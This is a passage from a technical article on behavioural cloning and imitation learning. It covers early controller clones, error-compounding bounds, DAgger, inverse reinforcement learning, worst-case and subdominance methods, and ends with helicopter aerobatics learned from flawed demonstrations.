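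A copy can also be less smooth than its demonstrator. One heavily pruned tree copied from the student's pole balancing performed well but reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as the student did. Bratko points out that it behaved more like a textbook control formula than like the student. It would probably have scored worse than the student on a standard that penalised motor wear.

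### Tighter turns in a simulated F-16

Michie and Camacho (1994) report in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* that their F-16 autopilot, which combined 72 learned behaviours, flew the aircraft "under tighter control" than the human pilot. In 1995 they published a notice titled "Behavioral Cloning: A Correction" in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 16, No. 2). Measurements that Camacho later published with a different colleague allow a closer check of how well such copied controllers fly.

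In that later study, Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, copied 90 level left turns that one of them had flown in an F-16 simulator, using instruments only. They trained on half of the turns and kept the other half for testing. In each turn the pilot had to hold a target altitude, climb rate and bank angle. The score was the average distance from each target, so lower numbers are better:

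| On the 45 test turns | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Copy built with C4.5 | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| Copy built with CART | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

CART, another program for building trees, builds trees that can output numbers and combine several measurements in one test. The CART copy beat the pilot on all three measures. The C4.5 copy beat the pilot on climb rate and bank angle but was worse at holding altitude, so whether it flew better than the pilot depends on how much weight the score gives to altitude.

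This is the best-measured example of the clean-up effect among the early controllers, and the pilot was trying to hold the quantities that were scored. But the pilot always stayed within the permitted limits of 100 feet for altitude, 1,000 feet per minute for climb rate and 3° for bank angle. Someone who aims to stay inside a 100-foot limit has little reason to correct a 20-foot error. In a fairer comparison, the pilot would have been told that even errors within the limits affected the score.

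Unlike the 1992 autopilots, the copies also had the deviation from the target altitude as an input and a design based on a theory of how people correct errors. One tree decided whether to move a control. If so, another decided how far to move it, and the controller then waited for the effect. Camacho and Brazdil built in the idea of steering towards a target and used the recordings to set the numbers. The table doesn't separate the improvement due to this design from the improvement due to cleaning up the pilot's actions.

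On recordings kept out of training, the CART trees were wrong about 37% of the time when predicting whether the pilot would move a control, yet they held the targets more closely than the pilot did. Prediction error is a reasonable measure of how faithfully a controller copies its pilot, but a bad guide to whether it flies better.

### Which crane operator did the copy beat?

Crane operators have to move a heavy load quickly without leaving it swinging. In *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001), six volunteers learned to do this on a simulator. They had to bring six quantities, such as the trolley's position and the rope's angle, into narrow target ranges and keep them there for eight seconds. They had to do this as fast as possible, within a limit of three minutes. Each volunteer practised 200 times, which took about 8 to 10 hours. All six eventually succeeded, though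 one still felt very unsure.

Unlike the Cessna pilots, the crane operators did not follow a common plan, and their styles varied widely. Some accelerated hard, let the load swing and skilfully cancelled the swing at the end. Others went slowly to avoid the swing. Urbančič and Bratko trained regression trees, which output a number instead of choosing from a list of actions, on recordings of individual operators. Sammut reports that here too the trained controller outperformed the operator it learned from.

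But Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, add that the slower, more cautious recordings were by far the most useful for training these trees. Trees copied from faster operators had trouble stopping the load from swinging. The task was to finish quickly, and a slow operator is easier to beat on time, so a copy that beats a cautious operator may still be slower than the fastest one.

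Suc and Bratko eventually produced a controller that finished faster than the fastest operator did in a recorded run, but it did not rely on imitation alone. They used the recording to derive equations for how fast the trolley should travel and how long the rope should be at each point. The controller then used a separate learned model of the crane's physics to work out the forces needed. The rope equation would have left the load about 1.3 units from its target, so the researchers corrected the equation by hand, using their knowledge of where the load had to go.

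A case from a telephone factory is closer to the managers' production decisions. Kerr and Kibira copied a skilled scheduler who assigned workers to stations along a simulated assembly line. According to Sammut, they trained the copy on 200 shifts and tested it on 25 more, with random variations. The copy did at least as well as the scheduler and achieved significantly higher output than a program built with traditional optimisation methods. It is therefore a good substitute for the scheduler, but "at least as well" is weak evidence that it was better.

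It is hard to say how often copies outperformed the operators they imitated. Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, report that in every task researchers had tried, they had produced at least one copy that was in some sense better than its human original. Bratko later wrote that they had observed the clean-up effect "occasionally" in all of these tasks. But Suc and Bratko report that typically well below 50% of copies could do the task at all. Success depended heavily on settings such as the amount of pruning and the assumed reaction time, and researchers tried many combinations, so the best copy can beat a person even if the typical copy fails.

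### Copies that fail off course

Even the successful copies were easily disrupted. Urbančič and Bratko report that a slightly different starting position could cause serious problems for the crane and flight controllers. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, write that a copy can fail entirely in situations outside the range of its training data. It has learned which action to take for each reading but not the goal the action serves, so it can't find a new way to reach that goal.

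Good demonstrations can make this problem worse. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading has almost nothing left to do, so the log contains few examples of how to recover from being 200 feet too low. In 1994 Arentz added random disturbances such as turbulence to the flight simulator, which forced the pilots to make corrections that the learning program could copy. The resulting controllers worked much better when flying conditions changed.

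The underlying problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the controller encounters in use. A controller can cause this shift through its own mistakes. If a small mistake takes the aircraft a little low, where the training data contains fewer examples, the controller is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the aircraft lower still.

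Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 how bad this can get, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates their result. Consider a task with H steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. Let ε be the copy's average error rate per step in the situations that the demonstrator reaches, where an error is any action that differs from the demonstrator's.

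Start the copy and the demonstrator in the same situation, with the same luck. Until the copy's first error, both take the same actions and earn the same points. The chance that the copy errs at least once can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which is Hε. After an error, the copy might earn nothing more while the demonstrator earns every remaining point, a loss of at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most the chance of an error times the largest possible cost:

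J(demonstrator) − J(copy) ≤ Hε × H = H²ε.

With an error rate of 0.1%, a copy can lose up to 10 points in a task of 100 steps and up to 40 in a task of 200 steps, because doubling the length quadruples the possible loss. In a task of 1,000 steps, it can lose all 1,000 points.

A copy's losses can in fact grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a driver earns one point for each step on the road and nothing after leaving it. A copy with a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step loses an average of 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200. If the car could return immediately after each error and lost only the point for that step, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 points. Ross and Bagnell showed that quadratic growth can occur even in a world with only three possible situations.

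The bound limits how far the copy can fall below the demonstrator but doesn't guarantee a gain. The same argument also limits any average gain to H²ε, because the two earn the same score on every run without an error. At an error rate of 0.1%, a copy can average at most 10 points more than its demonstrator over 100 steps. To win by a large margin, a copy has to depart from its demonstrator often enough, or at important enough moments, and the departures have to help. Pruning produces helpful departures when the pilot's stray actions are harmful.

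### Asking the demonstrator about the copy's mistakes

Arentz's disturbances put pilots in difficult situations, but not necessarily the ones that a particular copy would get itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this with a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds:

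1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

The demonstrator can share control in step 2, so that an early policy doesn't crash at once. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the shared policy in round t as

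π_t = β_t π* + (1 − β_t) π̂_t,

where π* is the demonstrator, π̂_t is the current copy and β_t is the share of decisions left to the demonstrator. If the copy drifts 200 feet too low, the demonstrator's answers for that height go into the next round of training. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) sees this as the method's main advantage, because the demonstrator teaches the copy how to recover from its own past mistakes.

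A different calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the copy controls the first k steps and the demonstrator takes over for the rest. At k = 0 the demonstrator does everything, and at k = H the copy does. Each increase of k by one hands over a single decision, made in a situation that the copy has reached by itself. Let ε′ be the copy's average error rate in those situations, and let μ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Handing over one decision then costs at most μ times the chance of an error at that step. Adding up all H steps gives

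J(demonstrator) − J(copy) ≤ μHε′.

If the demonstrator can always recover with a loss of no more than two points (μ = 2), and ε′ is 0.1%, the total loss is at most 0.2 points over 100 steps and 0.4 over 200. Doubling the length of the task therefore doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it. If one error can ruin the whole run, μ can be as large as H and the bound is quadratic again, because no amount of labelling helps a controller after an error it can't recover from.

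The calculation holds however the copy was trained. DAgger trains the copy in the situations that determine ε′. Ordinary behavioural cloning lowers the error rate only in situations the demonstrator encountered, and ε′ may be much higher. The guarantee also requires a learning method that, over many rounds, does nearly as well as the best single policy would have done on all the data. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that many standard training methods qualify. It also reports that DAgger needs much less data for satisfactory performance and often performs much better even with plenty of data.

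DAgger takes more of the demonstrator's time, and Foster and colleagues point out that continued access to an expert can be costly or impossible. A crane operator who damps a swing by feel might also struggle to say what force would have been right in a recording of someone else's swing. The demonstrator's labels also contain their systematic errors. A pilot who always turns too late will also choose late turns when labeling the copy's flights, so DAgger makes the copy more reliable without correcting its late turns.

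### When longer tasks stop being harder

For behavioural cloning, the quadratic bound is higher than it needs to be in some important cases. It multiplies the number of steps by an error rate per step, without accounting for how the recordings' length affects what a copy can learn from them. Foster and colleagues instead analyse whole runs. They train the policy with the logarithmic loss already common in practice, and they assume that the demonstrator's policy is among those the learner can choose.

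A demonstrator who never varies gives the simplest example of why this helps. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 recorded runs, and training picks a candidate that agrees with every recorded action. A candidate that would depart from the demonstrator at some point in 1.2% of runs has only a 0.988¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, about 6 in a million, of matching every recording. The chance that any of the 1,000 candidates is this bad or worse and still matches every recording is less than 1%. This is true whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000, because a longer run gives a bad policy more chances to go wrong but also makes its errors more likely to show up when it is checked against the recordings.

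The loss then depends on how the task is scored. If a run is worth at most one point in total, for example for landing safely, a policy that departs from the demonstrator in fewer than 1.2% of runs loses less than 0.012 points on average, regardless of the run's length. If every step is worth a point, the loss can grow in proportion to the length H, but no longer with its square.

The candidate policies must also use the same parameters throughout the run, so that what the policy learns at one step applies at others. If it has to learn a separate rule for every step, the bound gains another factor of H, and growth is quadratic again when each step earns points. The demonstrator must be consistent too. Foster and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step earns points, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although it becomes linear again under a condition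 similar to recoverability.

They also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, methods such as DAgger can't improve on this form of behavioural cloning. They still think that asking the demonstrator probably helps in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why. In their own experiments, they copied trained programs that controlled a simulated walking robot and played the Atari game BeamRider. When they made the tasks longer and adjusted the scores for length, the copies fell no further behind the programs they copied.

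Those programs were much easier to copy faithfully than a person operating a crane or balancing a pole. Bratko notes that human operators respond to recent history and to their current goal, while the copies usually received only the present state. The two students who failed to write a pole-balancing program said that they relied on how long a reading had been moving in the same direction, but that their program received only its current value.

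## Imitation when the weights of the scoring standard are unknown

The copied F-16 controller that beat its pilot on all three measures wins under any standard that adds up the three deviations, whatever their weights. The copied controller that was worse than its pilot at holding altitude wins only under some weights. Several researchers have built imitation methods around this difference, assuming that people know which quantities a scoring standard will count but not how much weight each will get.

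The usual name for such a quantity is a feature. In driving, the features might be speed, collisions and time spent off the road. Write μ_k for a policy's average total on feature k and w_k for the weight of that feature. The policy's expected score is then

J = Σ w_k × μ_k,

where the sum runs over the features.

### Many scores explain the same behaviour

When the weights are unknown, an obvious approach is to infer them from the demonstrator's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell set out this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and named a key difficulty, degeneracy, in which many different scores make the same behaviour optimal.

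Suppose a driver can choose between three routes, which rate 8, 5 and 1 for speed and 1, 5 and 8 for safety. The driver always takes the middle one. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the fast route scores 1 + 7w, the safe route scores 8 − 7w and the middle route scores 5. The middle route is best for any w between 43% and 57%. Recording the driver for another year would not narrow this range, because the driver would keep making the same choice. Setting both weights to zero also fits, since all three routes then tie, but it would fit any other choice too.

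Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the score. For a class of problems in which the demonstrator's choices are partly random, they show that observing the same person in sufficiently different environments helps. In the example, roadworks might leave only two routes, one rated 6 for speed and 4 for safety, the other 4 for speed and 6 for safety. If the driver takes the faster one, the weight on speed, w, must be at least 50%.

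All of this assumes that the driver chooses the best route, in which case a controller that maximises the inferred score can only match the driver on that score. For the controller to do better, we have to allow for mistakes by the driver, and then more weights are consistent with the driver's choice. If we know only that this choice is within one point of the best, w could be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

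*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) narrows the range by using several imperfect demonstrators. Someone has to declare how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible score, and the method keeps only the scoring standards consistent with every declaration. If a second driver always takes the fast route and is known to be within two points of the best possible score, w must be at least 36%, which narrows the range to 36–71%. Kim and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied demonstrators can narrow the scoring standards to those whose best policy is close to optimal, even if none of the demonstrators is. But the declared limits have to be correct, and they can't come from the recordings alone.

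The other approach is to leave the weights unknown and look for a policy that does acceptably whatever they are.

### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a policy whose feature averages are all close to the demonstrator's. Suppose every average is within ε of the demonstrator's, and the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs, add up to at most one. Then

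|J(copy) − J(demonstrator)| = |Σ w_k × (μ_k(copy) − μ_k(demonstrator))| ≤ Σ |w_k| × ε ≤ ε.

If the demonstrator averages 5 on speed and 5 on safety, and the copy averages 5.1 and 4.9, their scores differ by at most 0.1, whether speed raises the score, lowers it or has no effect on it.

The result resembles the identity for exact copies but requires less, because two policies can take different actions and still have the same feature averages. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) similarly stresses that a learner can match a demonstrator's reward without matching their distribution of behaviour. If a question has two equally good answers, a learner who always gives the first one earns the same reward as a demonstrator who alternates between them.

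Abbeel and Ng's procedure repeatedly guesses a score and trains a policy on it:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature averages.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

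At the end, some mixture of the listed policies has averages within ε of the demonstrator's. At the start of each run, the controller picks one policy at random, using the mixture's proportions as probabilities, and follows it throughout. The weights found along the way may differ from the demonstrator's real ones.

In simulated grid worlds, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions directly. But Syed and Schapire (2007) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that its guarantee keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's, so the apprentice can't do much better or much worse.

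In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that meant hitting as many other cars as possible. The features recorded the car's lane, whether it was off the road and how close it was to the nearest car in its lane. The collision feature averaged 0.117 for the nasty driver and 0.133 for the controller trained to imitate that driver. For the "nice" style, which avoided collisions, it averaged 0 in the demonstration and 0.0001 in the imitation, so getting a safe controller requires a demonstration of safe driving.

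The matching was also fairly loose. The nasty driver averaged 0.47 on the middle-lane feature, while the copy averaged 0.32. Under a standard that counted only time in the middle lane, their scores would differ by 0.15. The guarantee is therefore limited by the feature with the largest mismatch.

For any weights within the limit, at least one policy on the procedure's list scores at most ε below the demonstrator, and some may score much higher. A designer who knows the new standard could pick one of those. Abbeel and Ng chose their driving policies by inspection, but they looked for resemblance to the demonstrator's driving. Choosing for quality would add information that was not in the demonstrations.

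### Winning under the least favourable weights

Syed and Schapire add one assumption, that we know which direction of each feature is better. They write every feature so that more is better, which means that no weight is negative, and they make the weights add up to one. They then treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst against the demonstrator. The learner's best result is

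v* = max over policies of [ min over weights of Σ w_k × (μ_k(policy) − μ_k(demonstrator)) ].

The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner's margin is smallest, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest value.

Suppose a demonstrator scores 5 on speed and 5 on safety. A policy that scores 6 on speed and 7 on safety has margins of 1 and 2, so it wins by at least one point under every weighting. A policy that scores 9 and 4 has margins of 4 and −1. Syed and Schapire's rule rejects this policy when it is considered on its own, because it loses by a point if only safety counts. Yet both policies score 6.5 with equal weights, and the second loses to the demonstrator only if speed has a weight below 20%. The rule is therefore very cautious, and someone who is confident that speed will count for at least a fifth of the score gives up a good policy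 by following it.

The learner can also mix policies, and the rejected policy can be useful in a mixture. Suppose the controller follows the 9-and-4 policy on one run in six and the 6-and-7 policy on the others. It then averages 6.5 on both features, which guarantees a margin of 1.5 points, more than either policy guarantees alone. The guarantee covers only the average, and on one run in six the car drives with a safety score of 4.

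The value v* is never negative. If the opponent had to choose the weights first, the learner could respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order of play does not change the value of a game like this, so the learner can do as well when it moves first.

The same theorem shows when the learner can be sure of beating the demonstrator. If some weights of the right sign make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal, the opponent can choose them and hold the learner to a tie. If no such weights exist, which means inverse reinforcement learning could not explain the behaviour as optimal, the learner can win under all weights of the right sign.

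To find the policy, Syed and Schapire start with equal weights and train the best policy for them. They then shift weight towards the features on which that policy does worst compared with the demonstrator, and repeat. The final controller picks one of the resulting policies at random for each run. They tested this method on a simulated three-lane highway with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road, and compared it with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

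| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Worst-case method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Worst-case method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The method beat this driver on every measure, but it got the same results with no demonstrator. The improvement came from knowing that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. There is a similar doubt about the models of clinical judges, because equal weights often did as well as weights copied from a person.

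The fast demonstrator affected the result, arguably for the worse. No car can exceed the simulator's top speed, so the guaranteed margin over this demonstrator is zero. To match it on speed, the apprentice also had to drive at top speed, and it had a collision every two seconds. The apprentice still beats the demonstrator under any standard that gives some weight to collisions, but most people would prefer the car that was trained without a demonstrator and had no collisions.

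If the direction of a feature is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. The method then can't guarantee that its policy will outperform the demonstrator. If both "more speed" and "less speed" are features, any policy that is faster or slower than the demonstrator scores worse on one of them. Only matching the demonstrator's speed avoids this, so the method goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

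### Beating each demonstration by a margin

Both methods compare the learner with the demonstrator's average, which is easy to beat if the demonstrations vary in quality. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) therefore try to beat every demonstration separately.

They write features as costs, so lower is better. A run dominates a demonstration if it costs no more on any feature. Subdominance measures how far a run is from dominating a demonstration by a margin. For feature k it is

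max(0, α_k × (f_k(run) − f_k(demonstration)) + 1),

where f_k is the cost on that feature and α_k is a positive number that training sets. To bring the subdominance to zero, the run has to cost at least 1/α_k less than the demonstration. The total for the demonstration is either the sum over all features or the largest single value.

Suppose there are two features, each α_k is 1, and the learner's feature values are 8 and 5, where lower is better. A demonstration with values of 20 and 9 has a subdominance of zero, so it no longer affects training. One with values of 10 and 5.5 has a subdominance of 0.5, because the learner beats it on the second feature by only 0.5, half of the margin. One with values of 7 and 12 has a subdominance of 2, all from the first feature. Training therefore concentrates on the demonstrations that are hardest to beat. Poor demonstrations drop out without anybody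 having to identify them, whereas they would worsen the target if it were an average of all demonstrations.

Zero subdominance guarantees that a run scores better than the demonstration because the run's value on every feature k is at least 1/α_k lower, and lower values are better. Its weighted total is therefore lower by at least Σ w_k/α_k, which is positive as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. The weights can differ between demonstrators because the argument applies to each demonstration separately.

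A learner often cannot beat every human run on every measure, so Ziebart and colleagues minimise the average subdominance and report the share of human runs that the learner dominates. They call a learner 78% superhuman if it dominates 78% of those runs.

They also prove a guarantee for new demonstrations from the same population. A support demonstration is one that the learner does not beat by more than the margin on at least one feature. If 10 of 100 training demonstrations are support demonstrations, the learner will on average dominate at least 90% of new ones. Removing one of the other 90 and retraining would produce the same learner, because that demonstration had no influence, so the learner would still dominate it. The learner could fail to dominate a left-out demonstration only if it was one of the 10 support demonstrations, and leaving out demonstrations one at a time gives a nearly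 unbiased estimate of performance on new ones.

The experiment used recordings of 20 people who each moved a computer cursor to 300 circular targets. The researchers trained on 200 of these tasks and tested on 100. The six features were the squared position, speed and acceleration of the cursor, summed over time, both along the line to the target and at right angles to it. The learner dominated 78% of the test recordings. The comparison method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, infers the weights that make the recorded movements most likely and then calculates the best path for those weights. It dominated 50% of the test recordings, and at best 72% after the researchers removed the slowest recordings from its training data.

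This is a large improvement over the older method, and the demonstrators were real people, but it is weaker evidence that the learner is better at pointing. Three of the six features measure sideways movement, and Ziebart and colleagues mention that beating people on those was trivial, since a calculated path can be perfectly straight while a hand wobbles. People who want to click on a target also have little reason to keep their squared acceleration low, so the demonstrators were probably not working to the standard used to score them.

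### Fairer decisions and softer landings

Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, apply subdominance to fairness, where people disagree about the weights. Common definitions of fairness conflict, so a decision-maker who improves on one may have to do worse on another or on accuracy. Memarrast and colleagues try to beat existing decisions on four measures at once instead of choosing a trade-off. The measures are the error rate and three gaps between two groups: how often they get a positive decision, how often people with the same true outcome get one, and how often the decisions turn out to be right.

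The researchers used two public data sets. Adult has 45,222 census records, used to predict whether a household earns more than $50,000 a year, with groups defined by gender. COMPAS has 6,172 records, used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, with groups defined by race. The learner beat between 96% and 100% of the reference sets of decisions on all four measures, depending on the data set and on whether the researchers had added random errors. On Adult without added errors, it beat 96%, while the best of five other methods beat 42%. On COMPAS without added errors, the learner and two of the other methods all beat 100%, so that result is little evidence of an advantage for the learner.

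Despite the paper's title, Memarrast and colleagues generated the reference decisions with existing fairness algorithms, not human decision-makers. They added random errors, which are the easiest kind for a learner to remove. The learner also used the true outcomes in training, because it needs them to calculate the measures. Its success therefore doesn't show what it could have learned from decisions alone, or that it would outperform a judge who makes systematic errors.

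Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) return to control tasks in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. They start from Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which says that people facing hard decisions settle for something acceptable instead of looking for the best. For example, a novice may be happy with any landing that isn't a crash. A run that dominates a demonstration on every feature should be acceptable to the demonstrator, whatever their threshold and weights. Shah and colleagues therefore use subdominance directly as the penalty in reinforcement learning, without inferring any weights.

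The experiments tested this on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and making three kinds of robot move forward. A deliberately imperfect program provided 100 demonstrations for each task. For the spacecraft task, non-experts using a game controller also provided demonstrations. The table shows the average score on each task's built-in standard, which the learner was not given.

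| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Subdominance, given features | Subdominance, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole and cart | 116 | 70 | 198 | 200 |
| Lander | 113 | 164 | 268 | −269 |
| Hopping robot | 858 | 671 | 1,470 | 1,373 |
| Running robot | 686 | 1,283 | 1,591 | 1,463 |
| Walking robot | 891 | 526 | 1,688 | 2,592 |
| Lander, human demonstrators | 173 | −75 | 193 | −487 |

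With given features, the main version beat the average demonstration on every task. A method that learns a score from ranked demonstrations did better on the hopping robot, reaching 2,657. The margin over human demonstrators was much smaller. The main version scored 193, a modest improvement on the novices' average of 173, and the best human landing scored 303. None of the other four versions beat the human average, and the best of them scored 6.

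This version learned its features from labels that marked some demonstrations as acceptable and others as not. On the lander with program demonstrations, it dominated demonstrations on the original features 2.24 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did. No other method had a higher rate on that task, yet this version's average score was −269. Behavioural cloning of the walking robot also dominated demonstrations often, at 8.73 times the rate of a random demonstration, but it scored 526 while the demonstrations scored 891.

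Shah and colleagues give a toy example in which a learner beats the demonstrator on the features but fails at the task. Each step adds a penalty of 10 until the task succeeds. The demonstrator succeeds after four steps, for a total of 40, and a slower run succeeds after six, for a total of 60. A run that fails at its third step and stops there totals only 30, so it scores better than the demonstrator. Shah and colleagues fix this by adding an extra penalty to short runs, as if they had continued to a set length. The fix works because the researchers know that failure is bad, which was not in the original list of penalties.

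### What has to be specified in advance

Before anyone can promise that a learner will beat its demonstrators under a new standard, somebody has to specify at least four things:

- **Features.** The list has to cover everything that the standard counts, including how a run that ends early is scored. The standard must also be a weighted sum of the features, or at least never get worse when every feature improves.
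- **Directions.** For each feature, more must always be better or always be worse. Speed may fail this test, because a car can be too slow as well as too fast.
- **Start conditions.** The learner and the demonstrators have to face the same tasks from the same starting points. Shah and colleagues fixed the lander's initial push and the terrain for this reason. Ziebart and colleagues compared cursor costs as ratios, because otherwise the long movements would have dominated the training.
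- **Margin.** Beating a recorded run by a hair does not mean beating the same person's next run. A margin allows for this variation, but a larger one is harder to achieve on every feature.

The learner also needs a model or simulator of the task to work out what a policy's features would be, whereas behavioural cloning needs only the recordings.

The guarantee fails if the new standard counts something that no feature measures. For example, the policy that scores 6 on speed and 7 on safety might score only 2 on courtesy to other drivers, while the demonstrator scores 5 on all three. If the new standard counts all three equally, both average 5. If courtesy counts for more than a third, and speed and safety share the rest equally, the demonstrator scores higher.

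An exact copy would not have this problem, because it would be as courteous as the demonstrator even if nobody listed courtesy as a feature. A policy trained to win only on speed and safety may become less courteous if that saves time. Feature matching can also do worse than the demonstrator on features nobody listed. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features leave out, which is reassuring only when that part is small. Memarrast and colleagues likewise warn that their classifier is "oblivious" to any concept of fairness outside its measures.

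Adding more features protects against this but makes it harder to outperform the demonstrator, since the learner must avoid doing worse on any of them. Abbeel and Ng mention the extreme case, in which each combination of situation and action has its own feature. A weighted sum of these features can express any reward for actions taken in situations. But a policy can take one action more often only by taking another less often, so any policy other than an exact copy of the demonstrator's does worse on at least one feature.

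## Helicopter aerobatics and Atari games learned from flawed demonstrations

The features that make a helicopter flip good are hard to list, as are those that matter in an arcade game that the learner sees only as images. Researchers can instead work out from the demonstrations what the demonstrators were trying to do, allow for where they fell short, and optimise for that aim. A group at Stanford estimated the path that a helicopter pilot was trying to fly, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin estimated the score that game players were trying to raise. Both groups built controllers that outperformed their demonstrators, and in both cases much of the gain came from steps other than imitation.

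### One intended path behind several flights

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reported the first autonomous flips and rolls by a real radio-controlled helicopter. The controller followed paths the researchers wrote by hand, and it flew these manoeuvres at the level of a novice. Hand-written paths failed repeatedly for a harder manoeuvre, the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum.

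*Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) instead derived the path from an expert pilot's flights. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept about five of the better flights, according to a longer account, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010). Each flight was flawed in a different way, so together they contained information about the flight the pilot intended.

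Averaging the recorded positions second by second would not recover that flight. The pilot flies a loop slightly faster on some attempts than on others, so ten seconds in, the helicopter may be at the top of the loop in one recording and already on the way down in another. Averaging several flyable paths may also produce one that no helicopter can fly.

Coates and colleagues therefore treated each recording as a noisy, time-warped view of one hidden path. Their model of the j-th reading in a flight is

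y_j = z_τ(j) + δ_j + random error.

Here y_j contains the helicopter's position, speed and orientation and the pilot's control settings, and z is the hidden path. τ(j) is the point on the path that the reading corresponds to, and δ_j is a slow drift in position that is specific to this flight. A second equation ties the path to physics:

z_(t+1) = f(z_t) + β_t + random error,

where f is a rough model of how the helicopter responds to its controls, fitted to other flights, and β_t corrects the rough model's errors at that point in the manoeuvre.

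If the timing were known, estimating the path would be a standard problem, and if the path were known, so would estimating the timing. The procedure alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at how the flights line up in time.
2. Estimate the path that best fits all the flights and the physics, and the size of each kind of error.
3. Stretch or compress each flight in time so that it fits this path as well as possible.
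4. Return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

This removes random error much as an average does. If five flights each independently miss the intended position by 2 metres, their average misses by about 2/√5, or 0.9 metres. The loops on the estimated path were rounder and more regular than the pilot's, although nobody had specified that loops should be round.

However, the procedure would keep a systematic error, such as a habit of flying too far north. Coates and colleagues partly remedied this by adding the kind of advice an instructor gives a novice, for example that a good flip stays in one place and a good loop lies in a vertical plane. This advice came from outside the recordings, and the program treated each piece as one more noisy measurement of the hidden path.

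### Flying the path

Following the estimated path requires predicting how the helicopter will respond. During aerobatics, the rough model's predictions of vertical acceleration could be off by as much as three times the acceleration due to gravity. Much of this error comes from air that the helicopter itself has stirred up, which is hard to measure.

Lining up the flights helped here too, because the rough model made much the same errors at the same point of a manoeuvre each time. Coates and colleagues fitted a separate model for each moment t on the path and weighted data from moment t′ by exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²), with σ typically between one and two seconds. If σ is one second, data from one second away count for 37% as much as data from t itself, and data from two seconds away count for 2%.

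The controller then used these models to plan two seconds ahead, 20 times a second. It chose the controls that minimised a penalty for deviating from the estimated path, its control settings and the rate at which those settings changed. Abbeel and colleagues chose the penalty by hand but report that a wide range of penalties worked, probably because the estimated path was very close to one the helicopter could fly.

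The helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt. It also flew a complete airshow, with loops, rolls and a dozen or so other manoeuvres in rapid succession. Each autonomous flight provided more data on how the helicopter behaved near the path. Adding these data to the models reduced the typical position error in the airshow from 3.29 metres to 1.75 without any further demonstration.

### Compared with the pilot

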